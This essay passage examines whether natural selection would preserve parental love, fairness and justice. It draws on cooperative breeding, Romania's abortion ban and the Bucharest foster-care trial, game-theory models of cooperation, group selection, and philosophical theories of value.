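No other ape has babies as large and slow to mature as humans do. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy (2004), in *Comes the Child before Man*, quotes an estimate based on foraging societies that a child needs about 13 million calories before it produces as much food as it eats, at 18 or later. That is about 2,000 calories a day for 18 years. A mother cannot collect that much on top of her own food, and she usually has another baby before the previous one can feed itself.

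The more children parents have, the less they can invest in each. Suppose a couple can provide 12 portions of food and care over their lives, and a child's chance of reaching adulthood depends on how many portions it gets.

| Children | Portions each | Chance of reaching adulthood | Average number who do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 5% | 0.6 |
| 6 | 2 | 25% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 60% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 70% | 2.1 |
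| 2 | 6 | 80% | 1.6 |

The couple do best with four children. Selection would favour parents who invested heavily in each child, but not parents who gave each child as much as they could.

Children need constant watching as well as food. A toddler may wander towards a river at any moment, so this supervision can't be scheduled. An adult who is fond of the child will keep watching for years without orders or pay. The psychiatrist John Bowlby argued that babies have an inborn drive to stay close to a caregiver, and that they need a warm, continuous relationship, which he called an attachment, to develop normally. Hrdy accepts this, but thinks Bowlby relied too much on comparisons with chimpanzees and baboons, whose mothers carry their infants without help.

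### Pair bonds and shared care

Anthropologists long assumed that fathers provided the food that mothers could not. Under this "sex contract", a woman slept with only one man, and he fed her and her children. Love between partners would then help reproduction by keeping the father at home. But the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes has proposed that men in foraging societies such as the Hadza of Tanzania hunt large animals partly to show off and attract women, not mainly to feed their own children. Fathers also die, leave or come home without food. *Meet the Alloparents* (Natural History, 2009), which Hrdy adapted from her book *Mothers and Others*, reports that a father's effect on child survival in traditional societies ranges from vital to undetectable.

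Hrdy thinks humans evolved as cooperative breeders, a term for species in which group members other than the parents help to protect, carry and feed the young. She calls these helpers alloparents. With their help, a mother can wean a baby earlier and have the next one sooner without losing more children. If relatives gave the couple in the table six more portions, the couple could raise six children on three portions each, and an average of 3.6 would reach adulthood instead of 2.4.

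In many traditional societies, 40% or more of people die before they mature. Older siblings and grandmothers, especially the mother's mother, can halve a child's risk of dying in some circumstances. The imagined country might therefore have reason to support most of its grandmothers.

Birds provide some of the best evidence that shared care goes with long childhoods. In work that Hrdy describes, the ecologist Tom Langen compared 261 species of perching birds. In species that often breed cooperatively, young birds depended on adults for food for just over 50 days after leaving the nest, compared with just over 20 days in species that never do. This comparison cannot show whether helpers allowed the young to grow slowly or were needed because the young already did.

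Hrdy also thinks shared care explains human empathy. Unlike a baby chimpanzee, which has its mother to itself, a human baby with several possible carers had to work out who was willing to help and win them over by smiling or babbling. The babies who were best at reading other people's moods got the most food, so selection favoured an interest in what others feel. She believes this began as early as 1.8 million years ago, before humans had language or their present large brains. Nobody can observe those babies, so her evidence comes from living foragers and other animals. In laboratory tests, marmosets and tamarins, small-brained monkeys that share the care of their young, are much more willing than chimpanzees to deliver food to a neighbour.

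However, cooperative breeding does not require universal kindness. Animals that help raise others' young often do so only when they have food or energy to spare. Some dominant female meerkats kill their own daughters' pups, and a subordinate female may suckle the dominant female's young partly because the group will then tolerate her.

### Where parental love runs out

The biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1974 that selection puts parents and children in conflict over how much care each child should get. A mother is equally related to all her children, but a child is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling. Suppose six more months of breastfeeding would raise a toddler's chance of survival by 10 percentage points but lower a new baby's by 15. The mother would leave more descendants by weaning the toddler. But under Hamilton's rule, the baby's 15 points count as only 7.5 for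 the toddler, which is less than 10, so selection favours toddlers who protest. Weaning would benefit both mother and toddler only if it raised the baby's chance by more than 20 points, or more than 40 if the two children had different fathers.

Selection therefore gives parents less devotion to each child than the child would want, and sometimes none. Salon's 1999 review of Hrdy's book *Mother Nature* describes a village where mothers killed nearly 38% of the babies born over three years. Many of those women later became devoted mothers. In a village in Papua New Guinea, parents killed 41% of the babies born alive between 1974 and 1978, and 15 of the 20 they killed were girls. These are extreme cases from small places, but European parents in past centuries left millions of babies at foundling homes, and in some homes at least 80% died.

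Hrdy's explanation is that a mother who cannot feed a newborn may save an older child, or one born later in better times, by giving up the newborn. She told Nautilus, a science magazine, that mothers who kill a baby often do so before they begin to nurse and bond with it. She also thinks a mother's commitment depends on how much help she expects. In a captive colony of cotton-top tamarins, described in Natural History's *Mothers and Others*, mothers had a 12% chance of abandoning their young if older offspring were there to help and a 57% chance if they had no help.

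According to Times Higher Education's *Murderous side of maternal instincts*, Hrdy places infanticide at the extreme end of a continuum of maternal withdrawal that includes emotional distance and the denial of food. She suggests that babies evolved to notice the slightest sign of reluctance because abandonment was a more likely danger than a hungry hyena. A planner who wanted mothers to care for their babies would therefore make sure that they had help and food, whereas Romania's government demanded more babies from women who often had neither.

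### Romania's Decree 770

In October 1966 Nicolae Ceaușescu's government issued Decree 770 to raise the birth rate. Abortion had been the main way Romanians limited the size of their families. Women were having about 1.1 million abortions a year, an average of 3.9 in a lifetime, the highest figure ever recorded, according to *The remarkable story of Romanian women's struggle to manage their fertility* (Horga, Gerdts and Potts). The decree allowed abortion only for women who were over 45 or already had four children, and in cases of rape, incest, congenital defects or danger to the woman's life.

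The demographer Lyman Stone adds that the state banned the import, manufacture and sale of contraceptives, though not their use, and sent police to make women undergo pregnancy examinations. Our World in Data's *The human cost of unsafe abortions* notes that the government later raised the threshold for a legal abortion from four children to five.

The fertility rate nearly doubled, from 1.9 children per woman just before the decree to 3.6 in 1967–68. Then women found illegal contraceptives or abortions, and the rate fell to 2.9 in 1970 and about 2.2 in the early 1980s. In the late 1980s it was about 2.3, still somewhat higher than before the decree. After the government fell in December 1989 and its successor repealed the law, the rate dropped to 1.8 within a year and 1.4 by 1993–94. Economic upheaval probably explains part of that drop, but the speed of the decline in the first year suggests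 that the decree had never made people want larger families.

Horga and colleagues report that maternal deaths rose from 85 per 100,000 live births in 1965 to 169 in 1989. Unsafe abortions caused 147 of those 169, while deaths from other complications of pregnancy and birth kept falling. With 300,000 births a year, that means unsafe abortions killed about 440 women a year. The overall maternal death rate halved within a year of the repeal. Even a planner who cared only about descendants should count these deaths as a loss, because a woman who died could have no more children and often left young children behind.

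Parents gave up many children they could not support, especially during the austerity of the 1980s, and the state raised them in large institutions. Tens of thousands of children still lived in such institutions in 2001, when researchers began a trial in Bucharest. The children in the trial were born about a decade after the repeal, so the decree did not cause their births. But their institutions resembled the nurseries that a planner might build to reduce the need for parental care.

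### The Bucharest Early Intervention Project

Children in institutions usually do worse than children in families, but this alone doesn't show that institutions harm them. Parents may be more likely to give up a sick baby, and foster families may prefer a healthy one. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project is the only study to address this problem by randomly assigning children to foster care or institutional care.

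*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* describes how researchers screened 187 children in six institutions and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions. The other 136 were between about 6 and 31 months old, and their parents had abandoned them at birth or soon after. The researchers drew the children's identifiers from a hat to assign 68 to foster care and 68 to care as usual. Bucharest had hardly any foster care, so the researchers recruited 56 families. Social workers visited to support the families and encouraged foster parents to commit themselves emotionally to the child as well as provide food and shelter.

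The researchers did not keep any child in an institution for the sake of the study. By age 18, all but 13 of the children in the usual-care group had also moved to families. The trial therefore measures the effect of moving to a good family early, and probably understates the harm of a whole childhood in an institution.

Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022) found in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* that at 18 the foster care group had an average IQ of 73 and the usual-care group 65. Their statistical model estimated the difference at 9 points, but because only 95 people took the test, the true effect could plausibly be anything from about 1 point to 17. Young Romanians who had never lived in an institution averaged 95. Foster care therefore closed less than a third of the gap between them and the usual-care group, though some of that gap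 may come from differences before birth or in early nutrition.

Foster care had a stronger effect on attachment. Combining nearly 20 years of results, the *Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis* found that it reduced signs of reactive attachment disorder, in which a child rarely seeks or accepts comfort, by 0.61 standard deviations. It reduced signs of a disorder in which children are indiscriminately friendly with strangers by 0.35. Foster children also grew larger, but had about as many symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder as the comparison group. Most of the benefits lasted into late adolescence. PsyPost's *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* reports that the foster care group also had better everyday life skills at 18.

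Humphreys and colleagues studied why foster care raised IQ. The quality of early caregiving statistically explained 49% of the effect, and how securely a child was attached at 42 months explained 71%. The two figures overlap because good caregiving leads to secure attachment. Height, weight and head size, which might reveal the effects of better food, did not explain the difference. This suggests that the relationship itself mattered. But the researchers assigned children to families without controlling how much affection they received, and they could not rule out schooling or diet as causes.

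### How much timing matters

Children who moved from institutions to foster care before age two were more likely to form a secure attachment to their foster parents, according to Medical Xpress' *Early foster care boosts quality of institutionalized children's ties to caregivers* (2010). Each month of delay was also associated with an IQ about 0.8 points lower at 18, though this result was only borderline statistically significant. *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* reports on a separate study of Romanian children adopted by English families, in which those who had spent less than six months in institutions were largely unaffected. Neither study randomised when children left institutions.

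Later care matters too. Across the Bucharest study's combined measures of mind and body, the advantage of moving to foster care earlier had faded by adolescence, but children still with their first foster family did better than those who had left it. Troubled children may be more likely to lose a placement, so their problems could be a cause as well as a result of leaving.

Hare, Psouni and colleagues (2025), in *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents*, asked 16-year-olds from the trial to make up stories from prompts, such as a child doing badly in a maths test. They scored how far the parents and friends in the stories noticed distress and helped. Young people who had lived in institutions told stories with less of this support than those who had not. Those in the foster care group scored only slightly higher than those in the usual-care group,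 a difference that could easily be due to chance. The quality of care at ages 8 and 12 was more closely linked to the stories than care in the first few years, so a planner could not expect devoted nurses in the first two years to be enough.

Family care did not improve every physical health outcome. *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* (Mens, Jopling and colleagues, 2026), the latest follow-up, found that at about age 22 the foster care group had a higher body mass index and larger waists than the usual-care group, perhaps because they had grown so quickly after leaving the institutions.

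### What a planner would keep

The imagined country needs adults who can run a farm, keep a bargain and look after a baby. Institutions like those in Bucharest kept children alive but left many badly prepared to do these things. A planner who counted only births might not notice the harm, but one who counted grandchildren would have good reason to give every infant a devoted carer.

This reason is not conclusive, because fitness depends on how many descendants people have rather than how competent they are. The Bucharest follow-ups measured IQ, health and relationships, but not how many children the participants had, and at 22 they were too young for a final count anyway. A lower IQ need not mean fewer children. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui found that in modern Britain, people whose genes predict more education have slightly fewer children.

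Cost also matters. If the country could raise two children in an institution for the price of one in a family, institutions would yield more grandchildren for the same money unless adults who grew up in them had less than half as many surviving children as those raised in families. Growing up in an institution could do that much damage where parents must grow their own food and no welfare state helps those who fail, but it might not in a rich country.

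The planner might also find a substitute for parental love. The trial compared supported families with poor institutions, so it didn't test whether skilled, attentive carers who felt no love for the children would do as well. The foster parents were salaried strangers, so the trial does show that carers need not be relatives or unpaid.

Similarly, a large American study of day care followed 1,364 children and found that the sensitivity of their carers, whether mothers or paid staff, predicted their later behaviour better than the time they spent away from their mothers. Day care had no detectable ill effects if children were secure with their parents and the centre was good. In Natural History, Hrdy writes that the staff of a good centre "acted like committed kin". Such centres had plenty of staff who stayed for years, but the centres were rare and expensive. The best substitute in use for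 parents' love was therefore something close to affection, and it cost more than the affection most parents give free. If somebody invented a cheaper substitute that worked, the planner would no longer need parents' love.

Until then, selection and the planner would both preserve parental love, but only as far as it increased the number of descendants. A healthy two-year-old would have a devoted carer, but a disabled newborn in a bad year might not, unless affection is as hard to withhold selectively as Darwin thought sympathy was.

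## Does selection favour virtue and justice?

Parents' love goes mainly to children who carry their genes, so Hamilton's rule can explain much of it. Virtue and justice also apply between strangers, for whom the rule predicts no sacrifice. A farmer who loses out by keeping a promise to an unrelated neighbour will leave fewer descendants than one who breaks such a promise, unless somebody later makes up his loss. Whether selection favours virtue and justice therefore depends largely on whether honest and fair people get enough in return.

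### Keeping promises

The political scientist Robert Axelrod and W. D. Hamilton studied this problem in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981), using a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two farmers agree to help with each other's harvest. If both keep the agreement, each scores 3 points, which stand for surviving offspring. If both break it, each scores 1. If only one breaks it, he scores 5 and the other scores 0. Each farmer scores more by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does, so two farmers who will never meet again would both break it and get 1 point each instead of 3.

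Farmers who may meet again can do better with a strategy called tit-for-tat, which is to cooperate at the first meeting and then do whatever the other player did last time. Let *w* be the chance, after each meeting, that the same two will meet again. Two tit-for-tat players score 3 every time, so each expects a total of 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, which equals 3/(1 − *w*). A different strategy can invade only if it scores more than this against them. Two rivals are the hardest to keep out:

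- A player who always defects scores 5 at the first meeting and 1 at every later one, a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). This is no more than 3/(1 − *w*) as long as *w* is at least 1/2.
- A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating scores 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, a total of 5/(1 − *w*²). This is no more than 3/(1 − *w*) as long as 3(1 + *w*) is at least 5, so *w* must be at least 2/3.

Axelrod and Hamilton proved that if neither of these rivals can invade, no other single strategy can. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat is therefore safe from invasion by any single strategy if a pair of farmers meets at least three times on average. If *w* is 0.9, as it might be between neighbours, a tit-for-tat player expects 30 points against another tit-for-tat player, while a constant defector expects 14 against the same opponent. If *w* is 0.4, as it might be with a passing trader, the defector expects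 5.7 points and the tit-for-tat player 5.

A society of defectors is stable too. At a *w* of 0.9, a lone tit-for-tat player scores 9 against a defector, while defectors score 10 against each other. But if more than one in 21 of the tit-for-tat players' interactions are with each other, they outscore the defectors and can spread. Relatives who live close together could form the first such group.

Tit-for-tat also works badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other, and their average score falls from 3 to 2.5. People who cooperate unconditionally do just as well among tit-for-tat players, so they may become common by chance and give defectors somebody to exploit. Promise-keeping therefore needs some forgiveness of mistakes and some vigilance against defectors. Pinker thinks that gratitude, anger and guilt evolved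 to manage these exchanges.

### Fair shares

People can keep their promises and still treat each other unjustly. A landlord and a tenant may spend decades honouring a contract that leaves the tenant a tenth of the crop. The philosopher Brian Skyrms asked whether evolution would also lead people to divide things equally, and studied the question with fellow philosopher Jason Alexander.

*Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms, 1999) models a game in which two people with equally good claims must divide ten dimes. Each names a demand. If the demands add up to ten or less, both get what they asked for, and otherwise neither gets anything. The simulation began with a random mixture of demands in a very large population, paired people at random, and let each strategy become more or less common according to its earnings. In 62,209 of 100,000 runs, everybody ended up demanding five. In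 other versions of the game, between 57% and 63% of starting points led to equal division.

In 27,469 of the other runs, the population settled into a mixture in which two thirds of people are modest and demand four dimes, and one third are greedy and demand six. A modest person gets four from anybody, and a greedy person also averages four, getting six from modest people and nothing from other greedy people. Everyone would be better off if all demanded five. But a single fair person, who demands five, would get five from the modest and nothing from the greedy, an average of only 3.3, so fairness cannot spread from a few people. It can spread only once fewer than a fifth of the population are greedy, which in a population of 10,000 would require more than 1,300 greedy people to become fair at the same time.

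Equal division is more likely to spread when people deal with neighbours instead of strangers. Alexander and Skyrms simulated 10,000 players on a grid, where each bargained with the eight around it and then copied whichever neighbour had earned the most. Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, in about 16 generations on average. All the failures began with fewer than 17 fair players. When the researchers kept the copying rule but gave everyone new random partners in each generation, equal division won in only about 68% of runs.

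Fairness spreads on the grid because fair players in a cluster mostly meet each other. A fair player surrounded by other fair players earns 40 dimes from its eight neighbours. A greedy player at the edge of the cluster earns nothing from its three fair neighbours and at most 30 dimes from the other five. Players at the edge therefore copy the fair ones, and the cluster grows. Fairness would not spread this way if greedy players could seek out modest ones, since they would then get six dimes every time and do better than anyone else.

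These simulations treat strategies as copied whole, the way people copy a custom. *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing* (2022) gets very different results when the strategies have a genetic basis. For example, if people demand half because they inherit one gene variant for modesty and one for greed, two fair parents can expect only half of their children to be fair. This objection is weaker if people learn fairness as a custom.

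Equal demands may also have little to do with justice. In a review of Skyrms's book, Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999) argue that a disposition to ask for half has nothing specifically to do with ethics, because somebody might ask for half only because it pays. In *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, Torsell tries to answer this objection by modelling what people want as well as what they do. His selfish players care only about their own share. His fair-minded players also dislike inequality, so in a split of 7.5 to 2.5 they might value the larger share at only 6.25 and the smaller at only 1.25. But selection depends only on the goods players actually receive.

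Each pair bargains repeatedly, and both players learn from each other's past demands. The fair-minded players end up with more goods and take over the population, even if they start as a small minority. The result depends on how quickly different pairs settle on compatible demands and on which split they choose. Torsell contrasts this with an earlier model in which a dislike of inequality evolved only when players knew their partner's type. Selection can therefore favour people who actually care about equality under some conditions, but we don't know whether early humans lived in those conditions.

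### Choosing partners

In all these games the players must deal with whomever they meet, but in real life people can often choose other partners. Baumard, André and Sperber (2013) argue in *A mutualistic approach to morality* that this freedom explains why humans have a sense of fairness. In their account, people who shared costs and benefits impartially did best, because those who offered less than others lost their partners and those who offered more than they needed to were exploited.

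Suppose two equally good fishermen catch ten fish a day together. Either could find another partner who would split the catch equally, but he would lose the equivalent of one fish by searching. If one offers the other only three fish, the other will leave, because a new partner would give him five, or four after subtracting the loss from the search. He will accept four. The easier it is to leave, the closer the split must be to five each.

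Baumard and colleagues distinguish why morality evolved from the psychological processes that produce moral judgements. A fisherman may divide the catch fairly because he thinks equal shares are right, without thinking about his reputation.

In *Competitive morality*, Roberts (2013) replies that mutual benefit explains only part of morality, because people also compete to look like desirable partners. This competition could make them more generous than fairness requires, at least when others can see it.

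Partner choice gives people shares that depend on their alternatives, and these shares may be far from equal. If one fisherman would catch twice as much as the other with any partner, he can insist on two thirds of the fish. A widow on an island with a single boat owner can insist on almost nothing, since she has nobody else to fish with. A person too ill to fish is left out of the bargain.

### Muir's hens

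Selection may favour different behaviour if it acts on whole groups rather than individuals. The animal scientist William Muir showed how large this difference can be in an experiment on White Leghorn hens that began in 1982. Hens caged together often injure or kill each other by pecking, so egg farmers trim their beaks. A hen may lay well by bullying the others, which makes her a poor choice for breeding if the farmer wants the whole cage to lay well.

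In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) housed each family of hens with the same father together, left their beaks untrimmed, and selected or rejected the whole family. Each cage held nine birds, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*. Muir also kept an unselected line of hens, one to a cage, where no other bird could attack them.

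Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality in the group cages fell from 68% to 8.8%, about the same as the 9.1% among the hens that lived alone. The number of eggs per hen placed in a cage rose from 91 to 237 a year. Most of the gain came from longer survival, which doubled from an average of 169 days to 348, while the rate of laying rose by about a third.

A popular account of the experiment uses a different comparison line, bred from the most productive hen in each cage. In ProSocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), the biologist David Sloan Wilson writes that after several generations of this breeding, only three hens were left alive in a cage of nine. Muir's 1996 comparison was with unselected hens. But Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, confirm that related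 work compared the two methods directly, and that selecting individual birds made survival worse.

Muir's cage-mates were at least half-sisters, so a hen that spared the others also spared birds likely to share her genes. To test how much this matters, Muir and colleagues bred quail for weight over 17 rounds, using the same statistical method for birds in family groups and birds in groups of unrelated birds. In the family groups, weight rose by 1.30 grams a round, compared with 0.13 grams in the others, and fewer birds died. Kinship therefore accounts for much of the method's effect. But kinship may not always be necessary, because the biologist Michael Wade changed the population size of flour beetles by selecting among groups he had formed at random.

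The planner of the imagined country could copy Muir by letting only the most productive villages have children. Competition among families would not select villages this way unless whole villages regularly failed and few people moved between them. Muir told ProSocial World that one company bred pigs by group, but its new owners got rid of them because other pigs beat them up when the two kinds mixed. Selection by cage also favours peace only inside the cage, so a hen that was gentle with her sisters but would have killed any stranger could have passed Muir's test.

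### The dispute over groups of people

Pinker argues that humans did not get their virtues from the competition between tribes that Darwin described. A successful gene makes many copies of itself that come to outnumber its rivals, but Rome conquered much of the ancient world as one growing state. Rome's leaders also designed its laws and tactics, whereas mutations are random. Pinker would therefore describe the spread of Roman institutions as history, and he thinks calling it "natural selection" adds nothing.

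Pinker proposes a test for inherited dispositions. If selection between groups had shaped people, they should sacrifice themselves for their group as readily as they love their children, without pay or pressure. He finds the opposite in the history of war. Men in small-scale societies prefer ambushes to risky battles, and tend to desert or hang back unless others shame or punish them. States have filled their armies with mercenaries, slaves and conscripts. In the First World War, some armies ordered men to shoot comrades who failed to advance. Soldiers who give their lives willingly tend to do so for a few close comrades, whom they regard as family.

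Pinker also warns against defining virtue as sacrifice for one's own group, because fascism would then be the most virtuous ideology. A person can be good by helping people in general, whether or not this helps their group compete.

In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson defended group selection. They showed that helpful people can become a smaller share of every group and still become more common overall. Suppose that two villages have 100 adults each and that children take after their parents. Each adult has two children plus a fraction of a child equal to the share of helpers in the village, but helpers each have 0.2 fewer children than this.

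| | East village | West village | Both villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers among the adults | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Children per helper | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.48 |
| Children per non-helper | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.32 |
| Helpers among the children | 79% | 19% | 52% |

Helpers do worse than their neighbours in both villages, but their overall share rises because most of them live in the village that grows faster. This depends on helpers living together. If half of the adults in each village were helpers, their share would fall to 48%. Even in the table, their share falls within each village, so the overall gain cannot last unless new villages keep forming where helpers live mostly with other helpers.

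Part of the dispute is about words. The helpers in the table have more children on average than the non-helpers, so a biologist could also say that selection favours them as individuals who tend to live among other helpers. Tooby (2012), in *Genic Selection and Adaptationism*, thinks nearly everyone in the debate accepts that the two descriptions are equivalent, and agrees that a trait cannot evolve if it lowers its bearers' average fitness, except by helping kin. The remaining factual question is how strong the effect has been in humans. Tooby wrote that nobody had yet established a clear case of a human genetic trait that selection opposed within groups but favoured between them.

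Customs may be a better candidate than genes. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that newcomers usually adopt local customs and that neighbours punish those who don't, so groups can stay different even when people move between them. Punishment can also remove the advantage of cheating. If the villagers fined non-helpers enough that each had 0.3 fewer children, non-helpers in the East village would have 2.5 children and helpers 2.6. Somebody has to take on the work of collecting the fine, but, as Pinker points out, societies can pay police and judges to do it. In the same exchange as Tooby, the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Sarah Mathew compare societies to beehives, where workers destroy eggs that other workers have laid. The hive works well as a whole even though its members have conflicting interests.

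If villages with honest courts grow faster, honest courts can spread, and for the imagined country it hardly matters whether this is natural selection or history. But punishment can keep any custom in place, even a cruel one, and competition between groups eliminates only customs that weaken a group.

### Despots and lost lineages

Power over other people can also give a man more descendants. A man with many wives can father hundreds of children, far more than one woman can bear. In *Despotism and Differential Reproduction* (1986), the anthropologist Laura Betzig compared about a hundred societies and found that rulers who could settle disputes in their own favour and kill with impunity tended to have the largest harems.

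Pinker cites the large harems of early states as evidence that these states relied on coercion. If a country has equal numbers of men and women and one man takes 50 wives, 49 other men must remain unmarried. Those men would gain from a rule against harems, but the ruler can gain far more descendants by breaking it than an honest man could by keeping a bargain. His sons may inherit his power and do the same. Betzig's evidence is a correlation across societies and does not show that rulers wanted descendants rather than sex or prestige, though their motives make no difference on the competition reading.

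Genes preserve traces of extreme inequality among male lines. Men inherit their Y chromosome from their fathers, so its variety today reflects how many male lines survived. Monika Karmin and colleagues reported in 2015 that this variety collapsed in much of the Old World several thousand years ago, after farming had spread. DNA inherited only from mothers showed no such collapse. At the lowest point, the genetic pattern looks like that of a population with one reproducing man for every 17 women.

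This does not mean that 16 out of 17 men had no children. Tian Chen Zeng, Alan Aw and Marcus Feldman proposed in 2018 that men lived in warring clans, each descended from a common male ancestor. Since the men of a clan had nearly the same Y chromosome, a massacre could wipe out a whole male line, while women's lines survived because women married into other clans. On this account, the killers may have been loyal and generous to each other. Léa Guyon and colleagues proposed in 2024 that many male lines could also disappear without violence, if clans regularly split between groups of close male relatives and some groups grew faster than others. We therefore cannot tell from the genetic pattern alone how much injustice there was.

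### Why powerful men accepted monogamy

Most societies known to anthropologists have let men marry more than one wife, yet monogamy is now the law in much of the world, including many countries with very rich and powerful men. Henrich, Boyd and Peter Richerson argue in *The Puzzle of Monogamous Marriage* (2012) that norms of monogamy spread because they helped the groups that adopted them.

Suppose a town has 100 men and 100 women, and the five richest men marry four women each. That leaves 80 women for 95 men, so at least 15 men cannot marry. Henrich and colleagues argue that such men take more risks and commit more crimes, since they have little to lose. If each man may have only one wife, fewer men stay unmarried. Husbands also stop spending their wealth on further wives and invest more in their children. The society becomes more peaceful and productive, and can outcompete its neighbours.

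Part of the evidence comes from places where men go unmarried because they outnumber women, rather than because of polygyny. In China, for example, crime rose more in provinces where the surplus of young men grew faster. This supports the link between unmarried men and crime, but not the claim that monogamous societies outcompeted others because they had less crime. Monogamy may have spread partly because other countries imitated Europe when it was rich and powerful, whatever had made it so.

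Henrich and colleagues also argue that monogamy lowers the birth rate. A planner who wanted the most births next year might therefore let men have several wives, while one who feared defeat by a more orderly neighbour might ban the practice. The ban is fairer to poor men, who can riot, desert or refuse to fight. Such bans did not always protect people who could do none of these things. Roman law, for example, allowed a man only one wife, but he could father children with the women he enslaved.

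### The unseen and the powerless

Hanson claims that selection rewarded people who broke norms covertly. For example, a farmer who keeps a neighbour's purse he finds on an empty road won't lose a partner over it if nobody sees him. Hanson supports the claim by drawing a parallel with predators, which he says evolved larger brains than their prey, but he doesn't measure how much cheating benefited the cheats. A reader of his blog, Overcoming Bias, asks why psychopaths are so rare if wickedness is so adaptive. One answer is that cheating becomes less advantageous as it becomes more common, so selection could maintain a minority of cheats, or a little dishonesty in most people.

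Selection may also favour some honesty in secret. Suppose the money in the purse is worth one sack of grain, and the trust of the neighbours is worth 50. Keeping the purse is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 2%. People are often wrong about whether anybody is watching, so those who are honest without thinking may do better than those who judge each case. Pinker similarly argues that people who are generous to strangers in anonymous experiments have instincts that come from a world in which hardly anything was reliably anonymous. But this protects honesty only while secrecy is uncertain, and a tax collector who keeps the only copy of the accounts can be sure enough of secrecy to steal.

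The childless old man is in a worse position than the owner of the purse, because he can do nothing even if everyone knows that somebody has wronged him. He has few years left to return a favour, and no family to avenge him or other partners to turn to. Young people might support a court that hears him because they expect to be old one day. But selection only weakly favours acting on that expectation, since what happens to people after their children and grandchildren can manage without them has almost no effect on how many descendants they have.

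A man without relatives may still get a hearing if the country cannot easily exclude him. A judge who is allowed to dismiss such men's complaints has to decide who counts as a relative, and can take bribes to decide wrongly. A court that hears everyone is simpler, and farmers may trust it more with their own disputes. But this protection is weak when the people to exclude are easy to identify. The courts of ancient Athens let any male citizen bring a case, but generally accepted slaves' testimony only if it was given under torture.

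## Would the loss matter if nobody missed it?

A slave in Athens could at least resent the courts, which accepted his testimony only under torture. Suppose that after many more generations, nobody in the imagined country resents anything. People there make no music, drop any friend who cannot help them raise children, and feel no discomfort when a judge turns away a childless old man, who doesn't mind either. Everyone is conscious, healthy and content, unlike Bostrom's assemblies of modules, which may feel nothing. If a traveller played them a string quartet, they would hear noise and go back to work. Most people today would say the country had lost something, but nobody there would agree.

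Such contentment is possible in principle. Skarsaune argues in *Darwin and Moral Realism* that selection shapes what people value by shaping what they enjoy. It could therefore lead later generations to enjoy digging drains as much as people now enjoy food and their children's welfare. Selection might instead leave people discontented, because pain and worry also motivate them, and a farmer who is never quite satisfied may plant another field. A contented country is harder to judge, though, because theories of value differ on whether anything is wrong with it, while nearly everyone can see what is wrong with a miserable one.

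### What the survivors feel and want

Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for its own sake and only pain is bad for its own sake. If the drain-diggers have as much pleasure as their musical ancestors had, a hedonist sees no loss. A hedonist could regret the change if love and music gave people more pleasure than digging drains could, but the survivors might turn out to be happier than their ancestors.

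According to preference theories, a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants. The survivors want grandchildren and have plenty, so by this standard their lives go well. Some versions count only what people would want if they knew the facts and reasoned well. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, distinguish these idealised preferences from actual ones when they discuss which values AI systems should have. The survivors' idealised preferences would include music only if they could still enjoy it. Someone who has never heard a quartet might want to hear one after learning what it is like. But if selection has removed the capacity to enjoy music, more information won't restore it or make the survivors want to listen.

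Many people alive today want there to be love and music in a thousand years. If their wishes count, the loss is bad because it frustrates those wishes, even though these people will be dead by then. Courts give the wishes of the dead some weight when they enforce wills. But few people would say that a woman makes the world worse by leaving a religion that her great-great-grandfather wanted all his descendants to keep. A preference theorist who counts the present wish for music, but not the great-great-grandfather's wish, has to explain the difference.

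The wishes of people alive today can count against losing music, even if their descendants will far outnumber them and won't miss it. Suppose the country has five million people now and will have 500 million more over the next hundred generations. In one future they love music and have it, and in another they want only grandchildren and have them. The 500 million get what they want either way, so the futures differ only in whether they satisfy the present five million, who prefer the one with music. The result could change if the second future had more people and every satisfied preference made the world better. But then giving people a craving for a harmless pill and handing out the pills would also make the world better.

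### Ross's two worlds

The British philosopher W. D. Ross believed that a loss can be real even if it disappoints nobody. In *The Right and the Good* (1930) he listed four things that are good in themselves: virtue, knowledge, pleasure, and justice, by which he meant happiness in proportion to virtue. He could find nothing else to add except combinations of these. Love between two people might be such a combination, since each wants the other to be happy, knows the other well and enjoys the other's company. In a later book he replaced knowledge with intellectual and aesthetic activities, which would include creativity.

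According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, Ross compared two imaginary worlds that contain the same amount of pleasure and differ only in whether their people are virtuous or vicious. By virtue, he meant acting from motives such as the desire to do one's duty or to spare others pain. He thought the virtuous world was better even though it contained no more pleasure, so he concluded that virtue is good in itself. He made similar comparisons for knowledge and justice.

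We can test this by comparing two countries with the same total pleasure. In one, astronomers have worked out why the stars shine, while in the other nobody has ever wondered. Or in one, the kindest people are the happiest, while in the other the most fertile are, however they treat their neighbours. Anyone who prefers the first country in both cases believes the second lacks something, even if its people don't notice.

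Hedonists reply that virtuous people usually produce more pleasure than vicious ones, and that a vicious world would be more likely to become chaotic. Readers who prefer the virtuous world may be responding to these likely effects, even though Ross told them to assume equal pleasure. The contented country partly answers this objection, because selection could keep people happy in their work without making them kind. But readers may still suspect that this happiness is shallow or about to end, and that suspicion could be why the country seems worse.

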